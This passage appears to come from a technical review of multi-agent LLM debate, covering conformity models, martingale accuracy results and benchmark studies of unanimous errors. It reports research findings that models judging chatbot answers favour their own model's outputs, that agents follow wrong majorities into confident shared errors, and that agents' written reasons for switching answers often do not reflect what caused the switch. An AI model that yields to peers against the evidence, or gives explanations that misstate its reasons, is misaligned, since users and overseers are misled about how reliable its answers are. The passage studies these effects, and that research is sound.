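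Okawa (2026), in *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, built a model of debate on this idea and tested it at temperatures from 0 to 1.5. The agents followed the protocol of Du and colleagues. In one task they chose between the letters O and I, and in another they decided whether Jane or John should get a job assignment. At low temperatures, even a weak preference grew into near-unanimity within a few rounds. Higher temperatures suppressed this growth. In a more realistic task, ten GPT-4.1 Nano agents built investment portfolios and concentrated them in US stocks, more strongly at low temperatures.

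De Marzo's group found that temperature had almost no effect between 0.2 and 1.0 in the 2025 study, or between 0.1 and 0.5 in the 2026 one, possibly because they shuffled the list of agents and drew new names for every query. If a model's choice depends on the order or names, its answers will vary between queries even when each one is nearly deterministic, and temperature will add little variation. Okawa also tested higher temperatures. A designer who wants to break up a biased consensus by raising the temperature would need to check that it works with the prompt in use.

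Low temperature can also produce unanimity without any influence between agents. If eleven copies of a model each choose one letter 60% of the time at temperature 1, each would choose it 98% of the time at temperature 0.1, and all eleven would agree in about 83% of groups without reading each other's answers. In Okawa's debates the bias also grew over the first rounds, so interaction did contribute, but the final level of agreement does not show how much it contributed.

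Okawa estimated each model's conformity and bias from how a group's split changed between rounds. Llama models, the base version of Qwen and DeepSeek had positive conformity, with DeepSeek's the highest. The GPT variants had negative conformity, so an agent became less likely to give an answer as more of its peers gave it. Yet groups of GPT-4.1 Nano still reached biased consensus at low temperatures. If the estimates are right, a shared preference brought those agents together despite their negative conformity. A forecast based on majority-following would give the wrong explanation for such a group's consensus, and would probably fail if the agents' own preferences were evenly balanced.

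Mixing models weakened biased consensus. Okawa compared groups made up only of GPT-4.1, Llama 405B or DeepSeek with groups that combined them, while artificially biasing the agents towards one option or the other. The average final $m$ ranged from −0.7 to 0.5 in the uniform groups and from −0.5 to 0.2 in the mixed ones. Parameters fitted only to the uniform groups predicted the mixed results closely. But an average near zero could mean either that the agents within each group stayed divided or that each group agreed, but different groups chose different options. Only division within groups would protect a user from a confident, arbitrary consensus.

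Okawa also found that mixing agents with slightly different temperatures, such as 1.4, 1.5 and 1.6, reduced bias and improved performance. The theory offers little support for this result, because averaging the three response curves gives almost exactly the curve for 1.5 alone. Something else probably caused the improvement.

### When one of the answers is right

Most of the opinion pairs have no correct answer, and neither do letters or songs. A group stuck on the opinion its members disfavour shows that lock-in is possible, but not that the group is wrong. The model may be biased towards the wrong opinion, in which case the "misaligned" group would be right.

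One of Okawa's tasks does have an external standard, because people had already judged which answers were better. Six copies of GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 compared pairs of chatbot answers, one written by each model. At low temperatures, the copies converged on favouring their own model's answers and agreed less with the human judgments. The same mechanism can therefore lead agents to agree on a wrong answer when they share a bias toward it.

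Weng, Chen and Wang (2025), in *Do as We Do, Not as You Think*, tested models on reasoning questions with known answers. Six scripted peers gave the same wrong answer, and the researchers measured how often a model then missed a question it had answered correctly alone. The rate was 24% for GPT-4o, 10% for Llama 3.1 405B and 95% for the much smaller Qwen2-7B.

A single response curve can match GPT-4o's rate only if $h$ is greater than 1, because the agent gives the right answer more often than not even when all the others give the wrong one. The critical value of $h$ is always below 1, so a group with that curve would always recover from a wrong consensus. But the 24% is an average over many questions, and it could also arise if GPT-4o always gave the majority's wrong answer on about a quarter of them and never did on the rest. A wrong consensus could last on that quarter. To forecast errors,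 researchers would need $\beta$ and $h$ for each question, or at least for groups of questions of similar difficulty.

Agents' past experience of their peers can even reverse the slope of the curve. In another of Weng and colleagues' tests, six peers gave wrong answers in five earlier discussions and then all gave the right answer to a new question. Llama 3 70B missed 70% of the questions it had answered correctly alone, compared with 33% when only three of the six peers gave the right answer. The model did worse when more peers supported the correct answer, which no curve with a positive $\beta$ can reproduce.

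The effect of correct peers also depends on the task. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) collects findings that even a few correct answers among the peers make a model less likely to follow a wrong majority on visual tasks. On multiple-choice questions, the paper reports that a single correct peer unexpectedly makes most of the tested models more likely to follow the wrong majority. A smooth S-shaped curve fitted to opinions would miss this second effect, and a single correct peer could matter most in a three-agent debate with a 2–1 split.

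## The claim that debate leaves expected accuracy unchanged

Most of the opinions in the response-curve experiments were neither right nor wrong. In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) studied questions with a right answer and reached a result much like the voter model's. In their model, debate does not change an agent's expected belief in the right answer. They concluded that majority voting provides nearly all the benefit of using several agents. Later papers try to avoid this result, mostly by dropping one of its premises.

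### Beliefs as counts

Each agent in the model keeps a count for every possible answer. The agent's belief in an answer is that answer's count divided by the sum of all the agent's counts. Each round has three steps.

1. Each agent draws an answer at random, with probabilities equal to its beliefs.
2. It reads the answers of the agents it is linked to, along with its own.
3. It adds one to the count of an answer for each time that answer appears.

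Suppose three agents read one another's answers, and each starts with three counts for the right answer and two for a wrong one. Each therefore assigns the right answer a probability of 60%. All three see the same answers, so their beliefs still match after the round.

| Right answers given | Probability | New belief in the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.4% | 3/8 = 37.5% |
| 1 | 28.8% | 4/8 = 50% |
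| 2 | 43.2% | 5/8 = 62.5% |
| 3 | 21.6% | 6/8 = 75% |

Belief in the right answer rises about 65% of the time, but the average rise is 6.7 percentage points and the average fall is 12.3. The more frequent rises offset the larger falls, so the expected belief stays at 60%.

The general proof is short. Let an agent have total count $S$ and belief $p$ in the right answer, and let it read $n$ answers from agents whose average belief is $\bar p$. It expects to read $n\bar p$ right answers, so its expected new belief is

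$$\frac{Sp+n\bar p}{S+n}.$$

If $\bar p=p$, this equals $p$, which makes the belief a martingale.

The proof therefore requires an agent's belief to match the average belief of the agents it reads. Agents with identical starting counts who all read one another meet this condition in every round. Each answer must also add one to the reader's count for that answer, regardless of who gives it, how confident they are, or what argument they offer.

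On a line or a ring, agents see different answers and their beliefs differ after one round, so Choi and colleagues' theorem no longer applies. They conjecture that short debates on such graphs stay close to a martingale. If all agents start with identical counts, accuracy averaged over many debates stays at its starting level on any graph. Each new belief is a weighted average of the old belief and the answers read, with weights that do not depend on what those answers were, so if all the expected beliefs are equal before a round, the round leaves them unchanged.

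Debate can change the average belief in the right answer when agents start with different total counts. Suppose one agent has 18 counts for the right answer and 2 against, while another has one of each. Their average belief is 70%. After they read each other once, it rises to 74.1% in expectation, because the agent with more counts barely moves. If the totals were swapped, so that the 50% agent had 20 counts and the 90% agent had 2, the average would fall to 65.9%. With unequal totals, debate therefore raises the average if the more accurate agents are also harder to move.

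### The same average with a different ending

Choi and colleagues compare their model to a Pólya urn, in which someone repeatedly draws a ball and returns it with another of the same colour. Early draws matter most. In the example above, the first round's answers make up 3/8 of an agent's new total, but the fifth round's only 3/20. In the voter model, one update can replace an agent's answer completely.

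The counts also never fall to zero, so no consensus is absorbing: an agent can always return to an answer that everyone has abandoned. The table compares this model with random copying for three agents that update together. In both cases each agent starts with a 60% chance of being right, and the counts begin at three and two.

| | One agent is right | A majority vote is right | All three are wrong |
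|---|---|---|---|
| First answers | 60% | 64.8% | 6.4% |
| Counts, after five rounds | 60% | 63.5% | 9.4% |
| Counts, in the long run | 60% | 63.1% | 10.6% |
| Copying, after five rounds | 60% | 60.0% | 31.5% |
| Copying, in the long run | 60% | 60.0% | 40.0% |

Both processes leave expected accuracy unchanged, but in the long run one produces unanimous agreement on a wrong answer almost four times as often as the other. Knowing only that debate is a martingale is therefore not enough to predict that rate.

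Real debates seem closer to copying in this respect, since nearly all the divided groups in Batra and colleagues' experiments were unanimous by round twelve. If three agents had no starting counts and based their beliefs only on the answers exchanged, a group that began two to one would be unanimous only about 46% of the time, even in late rounds.

The theorem covers one agent's accuracy, not the vote's, so debate can still make the vote more accurate on hard questions, as random copying can. If the agents started with two counts for the right answer and three for the wrong one, the vote's accuracy would rise from 35.2% to 36.9% in the long run.

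### Debate and voting on seven benchmarks

Choi and colleagues ran five copies of a model on seven benchmarks, covering arithmetic, school mathematics problems, professional medicine, formal logic, sentence completion, common-sense questions and judgments of which text was more helpful or harmless. They compared a vote on the agents' first answers with a vote on their answers after debate. The table gives average accuracy over the seven benchmarks when every agent read all the other agents' answers.

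| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.0% | 62.0% |
| Vote on first answers | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| Vote after two rounds of debate | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Vote after five rounds of debate | 70.5% | 67.6% |

The Qwen average depends heavily on arithmetic, where voting scored 99% and two rounds of debate scored 76%. On the other six benchmarks, debate beat voting by an average of 0.2 points. Llama's result is more consistent, with voting ahead of two-round debate on five of the seven benchmarks.

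Whether debate or voting scores higher can depend on how researchers extract the final answers from the agents' text. On the school mathematics problems, Qwen scored 75.3% with debate and 67.0% with voting under an extraction method from earlier work. When Choi and colleagues told agents to end with their answer in a fixed format, Qwen scored 88.7% with debate and 94.0% with voting.

A broader test also found no advantage for debate over voting. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (Ferreira, Liu and Zheng, 2026) reports more than 5,500 debate and control runs with 23 small open-weight models. Debate beat a single agent by three to seven points on tasks with room for improvement. It tied with or lost to a majority vote over the same number of generated answers, while using 3.4 times as many tokens. Some transcripts were too long for the models' context windows and lost text without warning. Correcting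 this alone moved debate from 1.8 points behind the vote to level with it.

To test the martingale claim, Choi and colleagues tracked the average accuracy of individual agents and described it as essentially flat. Qwen's accuracy on medicine fits that description, at 80.2% in both the first and the fifth round, but its accuracy on formal logic fell in every round, from 49.4% to 40.5%.

The largest change in accuracy may have come before these series begin, because the paper's round one follows the first exchange of answers. A single Qwen agent scored 81.4% on arithmetic, while the average in round one was 54.0%. Neutral mixing of answers cannot explain this 27-point loss. Choi and colleagues limited responses to 512 tokens, so unfinished answers may account for part of the loss, along with any harmful persuasion.

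They also ran a test on formal logic, with each agent reading only some of the others' answers. They held the answers from one round fixed and ran the next round five times. This is the better test, because a martingale is a claim about what happens on average from a given state. In six such comparisons across the two models, average accuracy changed by at most 2.3 points. But the average pools 126 questions, so opposite movements on different questions could cancel.

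### What a flat average can hide

Agents that strongly follow the majority can also leave average accuracy unchanged. Suppose each of five agents is right 80% of the time on half of the questions and 20% of the time on the rest, independently of the others. If all five then adopt the initial majority's answer, they will be right on 94% of the easier questions and 6% of the harder ones. Average accuracy is 50% before and after, but the share of questions on which all five agree on a wrong answer rises from 16% to 50%.

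Hu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection*, observed this kind of separation when seven agents judged answers on the JudgeBench benchmark. The number of correct judges varied widely at first, but within two rounds the groups had clustered at the extremes, with either none or all seven correct. Groups can therefore change a great deal while average accuracy over a benchmark barely changes.

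A stricter test would group the questions by how many agents were right at the start and track average accuracy in each group. If agents copy each other at random, accuracy should stay the same on average in every group, whereas if they follow the majority, it should rise where most agents started out right and fall where most started out wrong.

### Helping right answers survive

Choi and colleagues next tried to create a systematic pull towards the right answer. In one version, an agent that gave a correct answer kept it for the rest of the debate. This raised Qwen's average accuracy over the seven benchmarks to between 82% and 84%, compared with 76.9% from voting. But applying the rule required knowing the answers in advance. The rule also gives agents repeated chances to find the right answer and keeps it once they do, so some of the gain would appear even if the agents learned nothing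 from one another.

In one of two practical versions, an agent kept its answer if it matched the previous round's majority. In the other, each agent adopted the majority answer with probability 30%. These rules raised the accuracy of five-round debate from about 71% to between 75% and 76%. Their best average for any number of rounds was 76.3%, just below a plain vote. They seem to have preserved the advantage of the initial vote without adding to it.

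### Giving some answers more weight

*Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) drops the premise that all answers count equally. Its agents state a confidence from 0 to 10, and in the theory, each answer adds its confidence, rescaled to between 0 and 1, to the count instead of adding one. In the earlier example with counts of three and two, if right answers have a confidence of 0.8 and wrong ones 0.5, one round raises the expected belief in the right answer from 60% to 62.8%.

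Zhu and colleagues present a proof that expected belief in the right answer rises whenever right answers receive more than their proportional share of the total confidence, but the proof has a gap because it replaces the average of a ratio with a ratio of averages. Suppose three agents start with one count for each answer. Right answers have confidence 1 half the time and 0.1 otherwise, while wrong answers always have confidence 0.5. Right answers then receive about 52% of the expected confidence, more than their 50% share, yet the expected belief in the right answer falls slightly, to 49.85%. The error shrinks as the existing counts grow, so the general idea holds, but the theorem needs a stronger condition.

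In the experiments, Zhu and colleagues trained agents with rewards for correct answers and for accurate confidence. Debates among these agents beat an ordinary majority vote in 15 of 16 comparisons across two models, by 0.2 to 6.2 points. Rewarding correctness also breaks neutrality, so these gains do not isolate the effect of confidence. A fairer comparison is with agents trained only to choose the best answer, where both kinds of agent started from the same type of varied answer pool. The agents also rewarded for accurate confidence did better in 15 of 16 of those cases.

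To create those pools, the researchers sampled ten answers and chose five with as many different answers as possible. This raised the chance of at least one right answer from 79% to 91% for Qwen. Under equal counting, however, the selection can lower accuracy. If seven of the ten answers are right and the other three are all different, the chosen five contain only two right answers. Even so, untrained Qwen agents starting from varied pools beat a vote on six of eight test sets. This suggests the agents did more than count, although they also benefited from five extra samples.

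*Breaking the Martingale Curse* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, ICML 2026) replaces equal weights with weights based on how well each agent predicts the other agents' beliefs. Each agent forecasts the average belief of its peers. Its score is one minus the squared distance between the forecast and the actual average, and its weight grows exponentially with its scores.

Suppose four of five agents are certain of the same wrong answer and expect everyone to agree. The fifth is certain of the right answer and expects the others to be wrong. The fifth agent's forecast is perfect, so it scores 1. Each of the others is wrong about one of its four peers and scores 0.875. The final decision uses squared weights, so if the beliefs stay fixed and the growth rate is one, the fifth agent outweighs the other four combined after six rounds.

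The calculation would be the same if the lone agent were wrong and the other four were right. The score rewards an agent for knowing that the others disagree with it. It favours the right answer only if, as Liu and colleagues assume, agents that are right predict the others' mistakes better than agents that are wrong predict the others' correct answers.

The paper tests the method only on questions that a single agent consistently got wrong, where a dissenter is more likely than usual to be right. With GPT-4o-mini, average accuracy on six sets of such questions was 28.6% for ordinary debate and 19.0% for a vote. The paper reports an average of 49.9% for three rounds of the new method, but its six scores average 43.3%. Using the agents' confidence in their own answers instead of their forecasts gave 34.0%, so the forecasts appear to have helped. Without results on ordinary questions, we can't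 tell how many correct majorities the method would overturn.

In these experiments, ordinary debate was 8.6 points more accurate than a single agent with GPT-4o-mini, but 5.3 points less accurate with the much larger Qwen3-235B.

Giving one agent control also breaks the symmetry. In *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026), supporting agents send critiques to a leader, which decides how to revise the answer. The expected belief can then rise if the leader accepts good critiques more readily than bad ones.

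### Letting arguments count

Hu and colleagues drop the premise that only the number of answers matters. In their model, each response is evidence about the correct way to understand the question. For each interpretation, an agent multiplies the probabilities of the responses under that interpretation. Suppose one response is ten times as likely under the right interpretation as under the wrong one, while two others are each twice as likely under the wrong one. Together, the three responses favour the right interpretation by 10 to 4, although two of them favour the wrong one.

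The theorem states that debate is more accurate than an initial majority vote. It assumes that at least one first response favours the true interpretation over every other, and that responses are independent given the interpretation. Independence is hard to justify when agents have read each other's answers. One response that favours the true interpretation may also not be enough. If it is only 1.1 times as likely under the true interpretation as under a wrong one, and two others are each five times as likely under the wrong one, the three together favour the wrong interpretation by about 23 to 1. The theorem therefore needs a condition on the strength of the evidence as well as its direction.

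In the experiments, which used seven agents and up to ten rounds, debate beat voting in 15 of 22 combinations of model and benchmark, tied in one and lost in six. Gemini 2.0 Flash, the only proprietary model tested, gained on all six benchmarks, including a rise from 77.8% to 81.8% on LLMBar. Llama 3.1 8B fell from 81.8% to 74.0% on BIG-Bench. Most of the other differences were small compared with their standard errors.

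*Learning from Self-Debate* keeps Choi and colleagues' counting rule but adds a private critique, in which an agent also adds weight according to its own assessment of its peers' answers. Expected belief in the right answer rises if this assessment favours that answer more strongly than the agent's current belief does. The paper's training method aims to make that more likely.

In *When Debate Helps*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested directly whether arguments matter separately from the number of supporters. They held the candidate answers fixed and changed only the reasoning that an agent read. They removed stated answers from correct and incorrect arguments of equal length. Correct reasoning multiplied the odds of the right answer by at least seven compared with incorrect reasoning, in all four combinations of model and benchmark.

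Counting alone cannot produce this effect, but the comparison does not show that correct arguments are more persuasive than incorrect ones. An agent equally swayed by both would also favour the right answer more after reading an argument for it than after reading one against it. Debate systematically moves agents towards the truth only if correct arguments shift them further than incorrect ones do from the same neutral starting position.

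Zhao and colleagues' other results do suggest a modest net benefit for some models. Average accuracy rose from 76.5% on the agents' first answers to 78.5% after three rounds of debate. They applied the same final decision procedure to both sets of answers, so the procedure could not explain the gain. Further rounds of debate between copies of Qwen2.5-3B did not improve accuracy, as expected under a martingale, but debate between copies of the newer Qwen3-4B stayed more accurate than voting.

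## How often three-agent debates end in a shared error

Debate can turn scattered mistakes into unanimous ones without changing average accuracy, so the most direct test of the voter model is to count the outcomes of three-agent debates. These experiments often use three agents, and a group that small has so few possible states that we can calculate exactly what random copying predicts.

### What random copying predicts for a 2–1 split

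Suppose two agents give one answer, the third gives another, and all three update at once. Each agent might copy one of its two peers at random, or it might choose among all three agents' answers, including its own, with equal probability. The table gives the calculated probability of each state after one round.

| State after one round | Copying peers only | Own answer in the draw |
|---|---|---|
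| All three give the majority's answer | 25% | 29.6% |
| Still 2–1, with the same majority | 50% | 44.4% |
| Still 2–1, with the majority reversed | 25% | 22.2% |
| All three give the dissenter's answer | 0% | 3.7% |

Repeating this step gives the following results, which are also calculations.

| | Copying peers only | Own answer in the draw |
|---|---|---|
| Group is unanimous after three rounds | 58% | 70% |
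| Initial majority's share of those unanimous endings | 78% | 73% |
| Initial majority is no longer ahead after three rounds | 33% | 33% |
| Initial majority wins eventually | 67% | 67% |

As before, the initial majority's share is higher among the unanimous endings because those groups agreed early.

Real agents may give their own answers a different weight. If each agent keeps its answer with probability $q$ and otherwise copies a random peer, a split group becomes unanimous in the next round with probability

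$$\frac{(1-q)(1+3q)}{4}.$$

This probability is 1/4 at $q=0$ and never exceeds 1/3. If agents copy independently of one another, then at most a third of split groups can reach agreement in each round, however likely the agents are to keep their own answers.

### Which answer won

Batra and colleagues ran three copies each of Qwen3.5-9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 4 E4B. Their 2,400 questions covered knowledge and reasoning, moral judgment, and safety, and 1,700 had a reference answer. In a control condition, each agent received the same prompts without the other agents' responses and reconsidered its answer the same number of times. Comparing the debates with this control separates the effect of reading other agents' responses from the effect of thinking again.

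The researchers then took the questions with a reference answer on which the agents began split 2–1 and were unanimous after three rounds. The agents had agreed on the initial majority's answer in 76% of these for Qwen (95% interval 69–83%), 73% for Llama (67–80%) and 83% for Gemma (76–89%). The voter model's prediction is 78% if agents copy only their peers, which lies inside all three intervals, and 73% if they also include their own answer among those they can copy, which lies inside the intervals for Qwen and Llama.

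For Qwen and Gemma, the initial majority's share was also about the same whether the group ended up right or wrong. Qwen's was 76% in both cases, and Gemma's was 82% when the group ended up right and 84% when it ended up wrong. Llama's differed more, at 64% when right and 80% when wrong.

These figures don't establish that right answers had no advantage with Qwen and Gemma and a small one with Llama, because they group debates by how they ended. Under neutral copying, the two shares depend on how many of the initial majorities were right, and they are equal only if right and wrong majorities were equally common at the start. Neutral copying would produce exactly Llama's unequal shares if 40% of its initial majorities were right and the initial majority won 73% of the time. A test of neutrality would need to group debates by how they began and compare how often right and wrong 2–1 majorities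 survive.

### How fast the groups agreed

Batra and colleagues report that 90% of Qwen groups, 70% of Llama groups and 88% of Gemma groups made no changes after the first round. Under random copying, only a quarter to a third of groups split 2–1 would settle that early. However, the percentages appear to cover all 600 questions in the twelve-round runs, including those on which the agents agreed from the start. The widths of the confidence intervals also fit a sample of about 600.

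If 87% of the Qwen groups had begun unanimous, copying peers at random would also have left 90% of them settled after one round. Even in the control condition, 80% of Qwen groups made no changes after the first round.

The agents' loss of independence gives a better measure of speed. Batra and colleagues estimate $\rho$, the correlation between the agents' correctness on the same question, and convert it into an effective number of independent voters,

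$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{3}{1+2\rho}.$$

The effective number of voters is three when three agents' errors are unrelated and one when the agents are always right or wrong together. On questions where the agents' first answers disagreed, this number was 1.5 to 1.9 after one round of debate, 1.15 to 1.33 after three, and 1.02 to 1.07 after twelve. Agents that reconsidered alone for twelve rounds still counted as 1.7 to 2.1 voters.

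The correlation $\rho$ limits how many groups can still contain both right and wrong answers. If a share $p$ of all answers is right, the share of mixed groups is $3p(1-p)(1-\rho)$, which is at most $0.75(1-\rho)$. The next table compares this limit with the share of mixed groups under random copying, when every group starts out mixed.

| Groups still mixed | After one round | After three rounds |
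|---|---|---|
| Copying peers only | 75% | 42% |
| Own answer in the draw | 67% | 30% |
| Batra and colleagues' debates, at most | 38–52% | 15–28% |

The debates reached agreement faster than independent copying allows, unless many of the disputed questions began with three wrong answers that were not all the same. To explain the first-round figures, between 22% and 49% of the disputed questions would have to be of this kind, depending on the model and the version of copying. That seems too many, because most of the questions with a reference answer offered only two options, so three wrong answers would have been identical.

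Fast agreement also changes how to interpret the share of groups that the initial majority wins. In the long run, any neutral process gives the initial majority a two-thirds chance of winning. Suppose a share $f$ of groups has finished. Every unfinished group still has at least one agent with the initial majority's answer, so that answer has at least a one-third chance of winning there. The initial majority can therefore have won at most a share $(1+f)/(3f)$ of the finished groups.

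With the smallest $f$ that fits the three-round figures, this ceiling is 74% for Qwen, 72% for Llama and 80% for Gemma. The observed shares of 76%, 73% and 83% are slightly higher, but all three intervals extend below the ceiling. Neutral agents that tend to copy the same peer in the same round could therefore explain both how fast the agents agree and which answers win, but so could agents that mildly favour the majority.

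Agents don't always agree this quickly. *Minority Sentinel* (He, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) gave three models from different companies distinct roles, such as a conservative auditor that resists conformity. After two rounds of debate, the agents were still split 2–1 on 39.1% of 1,754 questions. Random copying leaves 56% of split groups divided after two rounds, so it would produce this result only if about 70% of the questions had started out split. The lone dissenter was right in 25.5% of the remaining splits, so a split was still a useful sign that the majority might be wrong.

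### Why a matching share of winners is weak evidence

A process with no randomness could produce the same winners. Suppose one answer to each question is more convincing than the other, and all three agents adopt it once they have read one another's arguments. If the initial majority held the more convincing answer on 76% of questions, it would win 76% of the time.

Restarting a debate many times from the same 2–1 split would show whether agents copy each other at random or find one answer more convincing. With random copying, the dissenter's answer wins some of the runs. If one answer is more convincing, it should win nearly all of them.

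Another test is whether agents switch towards the majority more often than away from it. Under neutral copying, an answer's expected share stays constant, so both kinds of switch should be equally common. In a 2–1 group, for example, the dissenter should switch as often as the two majority members combined.

Shu counted 270 changes of answer in the seven-judge panel, excluding cases where a judge's six peers were evenly divided. Of these changes, 96.3% went towards the peers' majority, whereas random copying predicts only slightly more than half.

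Some of those judges might have moved in the same direction without seeing any verdicts, particularly if the majority was right. Shu therefore also showed judges invented verdicts, drawn at random regardless of the program. When judges then changed their verdicts, 89.5% of the changes were towards the invented majority. The random verdicts were more often "correct" than not, and most of the programs were in fact correct, which may raise that figure somewhat. Even so, these judges clearly followed majorities more than they would have under random copying.

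Shu's judges also differed in how often they changed their verdicts on the same programs, from 0.7% for GLM-5-Turbo to 26.1% for Doubao-Seed-1.6. The judges' ranking was almost the same with invented verdicts. A forecast that gave all seven judges equal weight would miss these differences even if copying were otherwise random.

### More unanimous errors, with little change in accuracy

Batra and colleagues compared the groups' decisions on questions where every agent gave a readable answer at both the start and the end.

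| | Qwen3.5-9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Majority right on first answers | 88.0% | 77.3% |
| Majority right after three rounds of debate | 89.2% | 77.8% |
| Unanimously wrong after reconsidering alone | 6.6% | 11.8% |
| Unanimously wrong after debate | 9.8% | 19.2% |

For Gemma, debate raised majority accuracy by 1.2 percentage points over the initial vote. It also raised the rate at which all three agents agreed on a wrong answer by 3.6 points over the control. Llama's accuracy rose by half a point, which could easily be chance.

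By these figures, 91% of Qwen's wrong decisions and 86% of Llama's after debate were unanimous. A user who treated unanimity as a sign of reliability would miss most of the errors. Llama did worst on knowledge questions, where its rate of wrong unanimity was 22.9% after debate, compared with 11.0% without communication. Its majority accuracy on these questions fell from 75.7% to 71.6%.

Most of these shared errors came from majorities that were already wrong. When the initial majority was wrong, debate ended with all three agents on that wrong answer 76% of the time for both Qwen and Llama. Without communication, this happened 54% of the time for Qwen and 43% for Llama. Multiplying the 76% rate by how often the initial majority was wrong accounts for about 9.1 of the 9.8 percentage points of unanimous wrong answers for Qwen, and 17.3 of the 19.2 for Llama.

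Random copying could also produce the 76%. It makes 45–52% of wrong 2–1 majorities unanimous on the same error within three rounds, and it never changes a group that starts unanimously wrong. The total would be 76% if 50–56% of the wrong majorities had started unanimous. Testing the prediction would require separate figures for 2–1 and 3–0 starts.

On questions where the three Qwen agents initially disagreed, the share on which they all agreed on a wrong answer reached 40% over twelve rounds, compared with 21% without communication. The share reached 57% for one of the other two models, compared with 9% without communication, and 40% for the other, compared with 19%. There were only about 45 such questions per model, too few to rank the models. If agents copied each other at random, the rates with communication should be close to the share of wrong answers among their first responses.

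*Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* varied how many agents were misinformed and compared debate with a majority vote among agents given the same information. With one misinformed agent, debate was never significantly better than the vote, and on ethical questions it was worse for all three models. With two or three misinformed agents, debate did better than the vote.

The voter model predicts this reversal between one and two misled agents, as in the earlier example of agents that are right 70% of the time. It cannot explain an improvement when all three agents start with wrong answers, because they have no right answer to copy.

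The same study gives some evidence against neutrality. If the agents had equal weight, informing or misinforming one of the three should have a third of the effect of doing so to all three. On one task, a single correctly informed agent produced 48–81% of the gain from informing all three, while a single misinformed agent produced only 25–28% of the loss from misinforming all three, so correct information spread more readily than misinformation. The difference was smaller on a second task, so this result can't be used as a general correction to the voter model.

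### What moves an agent to change its answer

Pure copying doesn't account for a peer's reasoning, which moved Batra and colleagues' Qwen agents more than its bare answer did. The result was similar for Gemma, where reasoning accounted for 60% of the combined effect of the two. On moral questions, reasoning's share was between 66% and 70% for all three models.

The influence of a bare answer varied greatly with the subject. Seeing a peer's bare answer multiplied Qwen's odds of adopting it by about eight on academic reasoning questions, but had no measurable effect in tests of deceptive behaviour. A response curve averaged over both kinds of question would fit neither well.

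Agents often settle on a new answer before they write any reasoning of their own. Batra and colleagues interrupted agents that were about to change their answers and made them answer immediately after reading the prompt. In debate, 65% of Qwen's changes had already happened at that point, compared with 22% when agents reconsidered alone. The corresponding figures were 52% and 35% for Llama, and 49% and 13% for Gemma. An agent's written explanation for changing its answer is therefore weak evidence of what caused the change.

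How a peer is described also affects whether an agent adopts its answer. In separate single-message tests, changing a peer's stated track record from poor to strong multiplied the odds of adopting its answer by 1.8 for Qwen, 2.4 for Llama and 6.7 for Gemma. Describing the peer as a professor instead of an ordinary member of the public multiplied the odds by 2.2 for Gemma but had almost no effect on Qwen or Llama. A voter model can represent such differences by giving trusted agents more weight, as long as the weight depends on the agent and not on its answer.

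An agent that changes its answer may retain the knowledge behind the old one, whereas a node in the voter model keeps no trace of its previous opinion. *Silent Dissent* used questions that require an intermediate fact and looked for that fact in the model's internal activity. In all four models tested, agents that switched to a unanimous group's wrong answer still represented the fact behind their original answer, even when that answer was hidden from them.

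In exploratory experiments, strengthening this internal signal made agents return to their original answers in the two Qwen models but not in the other two. Some unanimous errors may therefore be easier to reverse than they appear from the agents' statements.

### Majorities lost and majorities repaired

Accuracy can change little even when many decisions switch from right to wrong and from wrong to right. Li, Liu and Yuen (2026), in *Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate*, counted the two kinds of switch separately. They ran 6,925 debates on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. In each, three copies of one model answered alone and then revised their answers three times. The prompt told agents to change an answer if they found a genuine logical error in their reasoning and otherwise to defend it.

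In 253 debates, the majority started with the right answer but lost it. Of these losses, 251 came from the 6,525 debates among four open-weight models, in which debate also corrected 804 wrong majorities. Li and colleagues used these 6,525 debates to test the simplest safeguard, ignoring the discussion and returning the initial majority's answer. This would have prevented all 251 losses but also all 804 corrections, lowering accuracy by 8.5 percentage points. The safeguard would be worthwhile only for a user who considered losing a right answer more than 3.2 times as bad as missing a correction.

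Over three rounds, neutral copying overturns about a third of 2–1 majorities, whether right or wrong, and no unanimous ones. It therefore predicts equal numbers of lost and repaired majorities only if as many right majorities as wrong ones start at 2–1. If right majorities are more often unanimous than wrong ones, neutral copying will repair a larger proportion of the wrong majorities than it loses of the right ones.

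The last two columns of the next table, calculated from this prediction, show how many of each model's initial majorities must have been open to change for neutral copying to produce the observed results.

| Model | Right majorities lost | Wrong majorities repaired | Right majorities that must have been 2–1 | Wrong majorities that must have had a right dissenter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86 of 1,016 (8.5%) | 98 of 987 (9.9%) | 26% | 30% |
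| Phi-4-mini | 112 of 1,094 (10.2%) | 174 of 1,067 (16.3%) | 31% | 49% |
| Qwen3-4B | 50 of 979 (5.1%) | 461 of 1,182 (39.0%) | 16% | Over 100% |
| Qwen3-8B | 3 of 56 (5.4%) | 71 of 144 (49.3%) | 16% | Over 100% |

Neutral copying could explain the results for Llama and perhaps for Phi, but the two Qwen models corrected more wrong majorities than neutral copying allows. Right answers may have spread more easily than wrong ones, or agents may have found right answers that nobody in the group gave at first. Missing or misread first answers could also have made a group look wrong when one or more of its agents were close to the right answer.

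Qwen3-4B accounted for 57% of the repairs, so the overall ratio of 804 to 251 reflects that model more than debate in general. For Llama, returning the first majority's answer would have lost only 12 correct decisions in 2,003 debates.

The timing of the losses is close to what random copying predicts. Of the 253 lost majorities, 59% first became wrong in the first round, 19% in the second and 23% in the third, compared with 52–57%, 27–29% and 16–19% under random copying. As with the winners, this match doesn't show that the agents copy at random, because some of the losses come from the Qwen models, which correct far more errors than random copying predicts.

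### Why the balance differs between models

Li and colleagues also compared how often different model families lost a correct majority. Each family's rate is an average over its models.

| Family | Models | Right majorities lost |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 1 | 0.0% |
| Google | 2 | 0.3% |
| OpenAI | 2 | 1.5% |
| Anthropic | 1 | 2.2% |
| Meta | 1 | 8.5% |
| Phi | 1 | 10.2% |
| Qwen | 6 | 25.1% |

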